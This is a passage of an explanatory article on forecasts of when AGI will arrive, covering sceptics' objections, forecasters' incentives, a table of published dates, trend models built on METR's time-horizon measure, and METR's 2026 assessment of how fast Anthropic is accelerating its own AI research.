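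Even if LeCun is right about language models, AGI could still come soon. If language models become good enough at AI research, they might discover the kind of system he has in mind. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests measures of progress that would work for any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. Human or AI researchers could use such a measure to look for a better design without knowing beforehand what it would be.

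The psychologist Gary Marcus doubts that today's systems generalise reliably. He thinks they do well on problems that resemble their training but can fail badly on ones that look only slightly different, which makes them hard to trust with a whole job. He restated his scepticism by disputing that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). His judgement of that model is not a forecast of when a better one will arrive.

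Amodei replies that training on tasks with checkable answers already improves models at other tasks. Zvi mostly agrees, but adds that models do worse on tasks further from their training. Amodei's point answers the claim that AI cannot generalise, but not Marcus's complaint, which is about reliability. A system can be much better than its predecessor at nearly everything and still be too erratic to replace an accountant. Patel concedes that GPT-6 can't do the work of his video editor.

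Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives the clearest date of the three. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he put AGI about ten years off, partly because models lack continual learning. A new employee remembers corrections from the first week and is far more useful six months later, whereas a language model generally starts each conversation with no lasting memory of what it learned in the last one, unless someone gives it notes. Karpathy's estimate predates the models of September 2026 by almost a year.

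Patel made the same objection for a year and a half, and he still thinks this limitation explains why AI can't automate most office work. But he no longer thinks it will delay AGI by much. Computers can check many of the results in AI research, so he expects AI to become good at that research while remaining poor at ordinary jobs. If automated researchers then make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, they could produce models that do learn on the job.

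All of these replies depend on AI being able to do AI research while it still lacks the abilities that the sceptics describe. One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is choosing what to measure and getting the right data, because a system can score well on a bad measure without becoming more capable. Patel answered that the first stage of training already has a good measure, which is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A study he commissioned of models' training data from 2019 to 2026 found that better data explained more of the progress in this stage than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through filtering and artificially generated text. Machine-learning researchers can filter and generate text without expert knowledge of other subjects, so an AI doing this research might be able to as well.

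Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, challenges this argument more directly. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, written in October after the September models, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering that large experiments require. He thinks this will make research much easier without making the resulting models "dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would then matter more, because engineering would no longer limit research. Patel's study is consistent with this view, since better filtering could produce the steady improvement Lambert expects. Lambert and Patel disagree about whether enough cheap experiments can replace a good idea. Mathematics gives only limited guidance on this, because checking a proof costs far less than training a model.

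Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is sceptical about the predicted consequences of achieving AGI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in AI as Normal Technology in July 2026, he argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he takes recursive self-improvement seriously. He could accept a date from Amodei or Patel and still reject many of the conclusions people draw from it.

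### Who gains from a short date

Company leaders have a financial reason to say that AGI is near, because investors will pay more for a company that seems about to automate most expert work. Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026 and stated in its prospectus that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). Even sincere leaders may give biased dates. 80,000 Hours notes that the job selects for optimists, because someone who expects AGI in 2090 is unlikely to found a company to build it.

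Some evidence suggests that Amodei is sincere. In 2007, long before Anthropic existed, he told a friend that AI would exceed the human brain by 2040, according to a New York Times report relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. He therefore didn't invent the general idea for investors. His date is now earlier, which might be due to evidence, incentives or both.

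Companies' spending is a better guide to their leaders' expectations than what those leaders remember saying. In February, Zvi noted that Anthropic was investing more cautiously than Amodei's optimism seemed to justify. Amodei explained that a company growing tenfold a year can ruin itself by overextending. His caution is consistent with believing in short timelines but being unsure of the exact year, and it suggests that "possibly this year" means a real but modest probability. The recent delays also cost money, and OpenAI said its September pause in training came at a "real competitive cost". However, warning that a product may soon be too powerful also helps to advertise it.

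The evidence from employees only weakly supports a common reply to the charge of hype, which is that employees and outsiders give similar dates. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophe within the next decade above 10%, according to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026). NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares vested, so he doesn't seem to have been protecting an investment. But both statements describe a danger, and neither gives a date for AGI. Patel also relays a conversation with an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months, or by about July 2027. Company staff do see new systems first, but this employee said the forecast was based on inside information and refused to say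 what it was, so outsiders can't assess it.

The outsiders are more persuasive, though few are entirely independent of the companies. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). But he gave his lectures in a personal capacity and used them to argue for slowing down, which is unlikely to help OpenAI sell more. The AI Futures Project does not sell AI models. Sceptics can have commercial interests too; for example, LeCun has founded a start-up that builds world models.

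Commercial motive is a reason to discount what company leaders say, but it can't explain why people outside the companies also expect AGI soon. A more serious problem is that insiders and outsiders increasingly rely on the same evidence, much of which comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI. If that evidence is misleading, forecasters with no financial stake will make the same mistake as insiders.

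### The main published dates

Each percentage below is the chance that the milestone arrives by the date shown. Altman, LeCun, Marcus and Lambert have no row because they gave no date.

| Source | Month | Milestone | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | None stated |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No major deliberate slowdown |
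| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No major deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027 | None stated |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 33% by November 2027 | No slowdown |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a forecast |
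| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | Almost half of respondents say by late 2028 | None stated |
| Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | Within a few years; 90% by 2036 | None stated |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None stated |
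| Hassabis | January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by 2030 | None stated |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, including robotic skills | 50% by 2033 | None stated |
| Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | None stated |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | None stated |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | None stated |
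| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (every task) | 50% by 2042 | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in non-physical work | 50% by 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in non-physical work | 50% by 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
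| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 50% by 2098 | None stated |

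## How do trend models turn measurements into a date?

A trend model sets out explicit steps for reaching an AGI date, whereas most people rely largely on judgement. The modeller picks something measurable, makes an assumption about how it will grow, and calculates when it will reach the level that AGI or some earlier milestone requires. Each step still involves judgement, but other people can see the assumptions and try different ones.

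### Two older models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report uses the human brain as evidence of how much computation general intelligence needs. Cotra made several estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. One estimate is based on the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, another on all the computation evolution performed in producing the brain, and others on the size of the brain or the genome. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing willingness to spend on training.

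Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the median date in Cotra's report as 2052, with an 8% chance by 2030, in its review of forecasting models. That date is based on estimates that run from about 10²⁴ operations, at the low end of the lifetime comparison, to about 10⁵², at the high end of the evolution comparison. If the computation a company could afford grew tenfold every year, it would take 28 years to go from the lowest estimate to the highest. The date therefore depends heavily on how much weight Cotra gave each comparison.

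Two years later, her own median had moved to 2040. According to Epoch AI, she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, and had come to think it more likely that scaling up existing methods would be enough. She was still using the same model, and the date moved 12 years earlier because she changed her mind about what AI needs.

New data can change the date such a model gives just as much. Tom Davidson later built on Cotra's approach in his Full Takeoff Model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research. His preferred settings gave 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that correcting for this gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

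Davidson had earlier taken almost the opposite approach. His semi-informative priors report, from 2021, ignores what AI can do and uses only the record of failure. Suppose researchers have tried to build AGI for n years without success, and that f is the chance they had of succeeding in their first year. The simplest version of the model puts the chance of success next year at:

1 ÷ (n + 1/f)

Every failed year lowers the chance slightly. If the attempt began in 1956, when AI became a research field, n was 70 in 2026. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance for the next year is 1 in 370, or 0.27%, and for the next ten years about 2.6%.

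The result depends a lot on f. Setting f to one half gives Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. The chance of AGI is then 1 in 72 for the next year and about 12% over ten years. But that setting is implausible, because it implies that AI researchers had even odds of building AGI in their first year.

Davidson also tried counting attempts by research or computing power instead of calendar time. That raises the estimated chance of AGI in recent years, because AI research now involves far more people and computing power than it did in 1956. Epoch AI reports his overall estimate as a 6% chance of AGI by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

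These numbers are a useful starting point for someone who knows nothing about current AI. The calendar version would give the same 0.27% for next year whether the best AI could barely play chess or could prove new theorems. Anyone who thinks that difference matters needs a model based on measurements of what AI can do.

### How METR measures the time horizon

The measurement forecasters have used most is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so it reflects how hard the task is for people, not how long the AI works on it. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

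*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It gave each AI model about eight attempts at each task.

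AI models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to this decline:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, and the chance of success is σ(0), which is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

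A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

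The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. On a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, the points lie close to a straight line. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They are more confident in this rate than in any one model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon together and leave the slope much the same.

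### From a horizon to a date

A trend model calculates a date from a starting point, a target and a doubling time. If the best 80% horizon in March 2026 was 3.1 hours and the target is a work-year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 645, which is 9.3 doublings. At seven months each, those doublings would end in the summer of 2031.

But the horizon has grown faster since 2024. By April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months, and Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, at four and a half. At four months each, the same 9.3 doublings would take until the spring of 2029.

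It's unclear which rate to use. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that the recent speed-up came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training budget, so he thought growth would probably fall back towards the older rate. But four months later he had shortened his estimate of the doubling time because new models had kept up the fast trend.

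The target is even less certain. Kokotajlo asked in the same post whether a horizon of one month would be enough to automate coding, or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. The table shows how much the choice of target changes the forecast date. Each calculation starts from a horizon of 3.1 hours in March 2026.

| 80% horizon required | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
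|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | Early 2028 | Summer 2029 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | Spring 2029 | Summer 2031 |
| Three work-years | Autumn 2029 | Summer 2032 |
| 100 work-years | Summer 2031 | Summer 2035 |

Requiring three work-years instead of one adds only about six months at the faster rate, because tripling the target takes 1.6 more doublings. For the same reason, errors in the starting point change the date little. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that noise in the human task times might make its 80% horizons about 20% too low. Correcting that would bring the dates in the table forward by only one or two months. If the starting point were ten times too high, correcting it would delay the dates by just over a year at the faster rate, or nearly two years at the slower one.

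The table gives dates for AI that can do very long software tasks. Such an AI might still be far from AGI, and the calculation can't show how far.

### The AI Futures Model

The calculation above assumes that the horizon depends only on the date. In the AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, the horizon depends instead on the inputs to AI progress. Companies may run short of chips, electricity or investment, which would slow the trend. AI may take over more of the research, which would speed it up.

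The model combines these influences in a quantity called effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm lets a company train an equally capable AI with half the computing power, the company's effective compute doubles even if it adds no chips.

The model projects the leading company's computing power and number of researchers, and uses these to project how quickly effective compute will grow. It predicts that the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, will arrive when effective compute reaches a certain level. In the original version, the forecaster used METR's trend to estimate that level, by guessing what 80% horizon an AC would need and extending the relationship between horizon and effective compute to that point. Before the AC arrives, AI that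 automates part of the coding speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster. The model's later stages, after coding is automated, cover AI's skill at choosing experiments and its progress towards superintelligence.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so the program runs many simulations with different values. The resulting arrival dates form a probability distribution, which each author then adjusts by hand for anything the model leaves out.

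METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reached similar conclusions with a simpler model, so they probably don't depend on some obscure detail of the original. But the two models share some basic assumptions, including the hard-to-check link between effective compute and the share of real work that AI can automate. METR lists that link and how to measure progress in algorithms as the two main uncertainties behind the dates.

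### Why the authors' dates moved

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 came with an earlier and simpler model. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timing had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

The dates then became later. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Much of the change came from rebuilding the model. With Lifland's settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than the AC, and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks this five-year difference down as follows:

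- About two years came from giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it can fully automate coding. The old model had ignored the fact that software improvements get harder to find, and it had a bug that exaggerated the help from partly automated research.
- About one year came from expecting the leading company's computing power and staff to grow more slowly.
- About one year came from taking account of the computing power that experiments need. Extra programmers are less useful if they have to wait for computers to test their ideas.
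- About one year came from new estimates of other quantities, mainly to do with the time horizon.

Slower-than-expected progress in the 80% horizon accounts for only about seven months of this delay. Most of the delay came from correcting mistakes and omissions that had been in the model all along. Finding them is a reason to doubt any single output of the model, including the newer ones.

In April 2026 both authors moved their dates earlier again. METR had released a larger set of tasks that showed a faster trend, and new models had kept up with that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model.

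In the simple calculation above, shortening the doubling time by that much brings the date forward by about 14 months, and lowering the target brings it forward by about six. This is only a rough guide because the real model works differently, but it suggests that measurements account for more of the move than the lower target, which was based on one person's impression of one AI model.

| Month of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the AC | Lifland's median for the AC | Main reasons for the change |
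|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | Rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster METR trend; Kokotajlo's lower target |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new ways of setting the target, and small changes to other estimates |

### Replacing the horizon target

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were dissatisfied with using the horizon to set the target. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that it was unclear what horizon an AC would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two alternatives to this method and combined the results of all three.

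They gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. His final date was earlier, partly because the full model allows for AI speeding up its own development.

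This method is appealing because an AI able to replace every programmer must provide a very large uplift, whereas the horizon it needs could be almost anything. Doubling the required uplift from 20 to 40 would delay the date by only about five months.

Nobody knows the present uplift. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The average in an April survey of Anthropic staff was 4. If Kokotajlo's other numbers are kept the same, a present uplift of 4 gives an AC in September 2027, 1.2 gives the spring of 2029, and 1.04 gives the spring of 2030.

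The doubling time is uncertain too. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would imply that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. But a footnote in the post shows that the two figures aren't comparable, because the earlier one is a median from some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a different kind of average. Kokotajlo's five months is a compromise between this evidence and the opinions of researchers he respects.

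The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method extends this relationship to the revenue the leading company is expected to have when the AC arrives. Revenue is easy to measure, but it can also rise without better AI, for example when a company moves chips from research to serving customers. The expected revenue at the AC's arrival is also a guess.

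All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's estimates, and he took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because he chose the numbers for each method and all three feed into the same projection of computing power and research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously picked values that fit their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland, however, looked at the simple uplift model's output before choosing his uplift numbers.

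The authors' disagreement may be a better guide to the uncertainty. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave a median of January 2029 for the AC, between the other two. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, Halstead by 2050, and Lifland by 2070. All three used the same model and evidence, and assumed that nothing except technical limits would slow AI development.

Lifland sets his date later than the model's output because he expects the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. He made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, moving its date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Kokotajlo mostly accepts the model's output but moves it one month earlier because events have been following *AI 2027* at about three-quarters of its pace. In November the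 AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again, writing that the intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 after all.

### The shape of the curve

The calculations so far from METR's trend assume that every doubling of the horizon takes equally long. *AI 2027* considered it more likely that doublings would get faster, even without help from automated research. This is called superexponential growth, and a small amount of it changes the date a great deal.

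Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 3.1 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach one work-year in April 2028, a year earlier than with steady doubling. It would reach 100 work-years by the end of 2028 and become infinite in July 2029, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1).

That final date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. If the best AI in March 2026 could manage only three-minute tasks, the same assumption would still give an infinite horizon in July 2029. A forecaster who assumes this curve has therefore mostly determined the date before looking at what AI can do.

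In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) criticized several parts of the model, including the superexponential curve, which he thought had too little justification given how much it affected the forecast. With the model's other numbers at their medians, switching to steady growth moved the forecast for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to September 2028. The authors revised the model while titotal was finishing his critique, but he said that most of his objections still stood.

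Lifland answered that the model was worth publishing if it was the least bad one available, because other people could see where the dates came from and improve the model. That is a good reason to publish a model, but it doesn't show that anyone should believe the result.

The case for the curve itself is theoretical. It rests on the expectation that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. No finite horizon could describe such an AI, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. Longer tasks may also stop requiring new skills. Someone who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task might require learning something new.

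The historical data don't show this bend. METR compared several curves for the period from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But a curve that bends late would look exponential until then, so the data can't rule it out. The theoretical argument implies that the bend will come, but we can't use it to work out when.

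The newer model keeps superexponential growth as its main assumption but lets users turn it off. In December 2025, turning it off while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings moved the forecast for the AC from late 2029 to 2034. With superexponential growth still off, using the recent four-month doubling time gave 2030. Much of the case for a date before 2030 therefore depends on either doublings getting faster or the fast rate since 2024 continuing. The curve's shape matters less when the model uses uplift instead of the horizon, which is another reason its developers now prefer uplift.

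### Running out of tasks

Evidence that could show the shape of the curve is getting harder to collect. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. A model that can do most of those tasks is hard to score because its horizon depends on a few successes and failures. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimates that noise in the human task times alone might make the best models' 50% horizons about 30% too long, though it can't rule out an error as low as zero or as high as 60%.

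The 80% horizon is shorter, so it has more room left to grow. But from 3.1 hours, it would pass 16 hours in less than two and a half doublings, or around the end of 2026 if each doubling takes four months. METR could write longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one, and it would need several people per task to get a reliable average. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have largely given up by 2027. Forecasters would then lose the measurement when they most need it to tell whether growth is steady or accelerating.

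### Clean tasks and real jobs

METR designs its tasks so that a computer can score them and a newcomer can understand them. Most jobs are not like that. An accountant may need to remember what a client said last year, notice that a document is missing and decide whether an answer is good enough to send. A model with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks can't necessarily do a day of the accountant's work.

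Kwa and colleagues found that, with task length held constant, AI did worse on messier tasks, such as those without clear feedback. They also tested AI on real fixes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on these fixes than the people who maintained the code, and AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. An AI with an eight-hour horizon might therefore be able to do only the work that an experienced employee does in an hour or so. METR later found that AI's success rate was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

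The gap can be larger outside programming. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. One METR estimate put a 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Defenders of the trend can reply that a constant gap only delays the date. If horizons for some kind of work are 100 times shorter but double equally fast, they reach any given length 6.6 doublings later. This delays the date by just over two years if horizons double every four months, or just under four years if they double every seven. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, and AI improved at about the same rate on the messier and cleaner halves of METR's original tasks.

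This reply works only if the rates stay equal. The messier half of METR's tasks was still much tidier than most jobs, and Kwa and colleagues say that their experiments don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate software engineering. If horizons for that work double every 14 months while horizons for METR's tasks double every seven, the gap will widen each year, and the further METR's trend is extended, the more it will underestimate the time needed.

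## Is AI speeding up AI research enough to bring the date forward?

Extending a past trend assumes that research will continue at the same pace. That stops being true once AI does enough of the research, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. If this went far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, though the company added that this is not inevitable.

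Whether AI can keep speeding up AI research depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its AI software. It can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips and get twice as much research done. The next doubling will be harder, because the company has already used the easiest ideas. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second will take nine months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the third just under seven, and progress will keep accelerating until it meets some other limit. If each doubling needs three times as much research, the second will take 18 months and the third 27, so progress will slow down even as AI does more of the work.

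Whether progress speeds up also depends on computing power. When twice as many AI researchers share the same chips, each has half as much computing power for testing ideas. Doubling their number might then multiply research output by only 1.4. In that case, if one doubling of software efficiency took a year and the next needs 1.5 times as much research, the next will take nearly 13 months instead of nine, so progress will slow down. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which offsets some of this, but it's hard to say how much.

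In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduce an economic paper on whether such feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. AGI could come sooner even if it isn't. If AI doubled the pace of progress once and never raised it again, a milestone four years away would be two years away.

### Faster workers and faster progress

People often quote a speed-up without saying what is going faster. Take a researcher who spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding four times faster, she finishes eight hours of work in five, so she is 1.6 times as productive. If research accounts for half of her company's progress and extra computing power for the other half, the company's AI improves only 1.3 times as fast as before.

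Under the same assumption, AI would have to make research 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, if computing power kept growing as before.

Early in 2026, the two kinds of estimate were far apart at Anthropic. In a staff survey, the median respondent said that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled productivity. In his February interview with Patel, Amodei said that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

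The next survey, for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold productivity gain. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed what this could mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would value its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without it. The post says that a gain of this kind would radically shorten its author's timelines, but that it is unclear whether Anthropic was claiming one.

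Counting code is a way to estimate productivity without asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He used several standard economic models, but assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before, and AI can easily write more lines than a job needs. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. His estimate is for individual researchers, so it would imply a smaller speed-up for the company.

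### METR's study of Anthropic

Measuring overall progress is more direct, and METR had an unusual chance to do this when its staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

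Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of what it saw. The list includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- computing power used in training
- records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become
- staff numbers, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on running AI agents
- internal surveys and counts of code
- about 15 interviews with important staff.

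The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR had asked for.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of the newest evidence comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9.

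A faster-rising score doesn't show what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out one obvious cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but is very unsure of this number and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI contributed mainly by helping people do research, and much less by working autonomously.

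METR considered the most dramatic productivity figures very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figures came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Staff using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR said that people had answered with little effort and that individual productivity isn't the same as the speed of the whole company.

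METR had other reasons for caution. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* describes a 2025 trial in which software developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them faster. In a later survey, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR doubted even those estimates.

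The 2025 trial shows that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all. It doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are slower than they think, because the AI they now use is much better than the AI in the trial. Staff reports of twelvefold productivity are hard to reconcile with the overall result. If research accounts for half of progress, doubling the overall pace requires research to go only three times as fast. Either staff greatly overestimate their productivity, or most of their individual gains don't speed up the development of better models.

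METR's staff had initially thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. Most of those who worked on the project came to believe in the doubling, though they still disagreed about it among themselves. Their change of mind is some reason to trust the conclusion, but outsiders can't see most of what caused it.

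### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR writes that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

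Even the full evidence would not have settled the matter. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR both to have reported the evidence honestly and to have weighed its ambiguities well.

Anthropic told METR that it was withholding confidential details that might help rival companies speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show rivals how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood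 against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable.

The safety argument for the redactions is reasonable, since a list of the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace would be useful to every competitor. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which were necessary for safety. METR has fewer reasons to slant its conclusions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also depends on those companies' goodwill for access like this.

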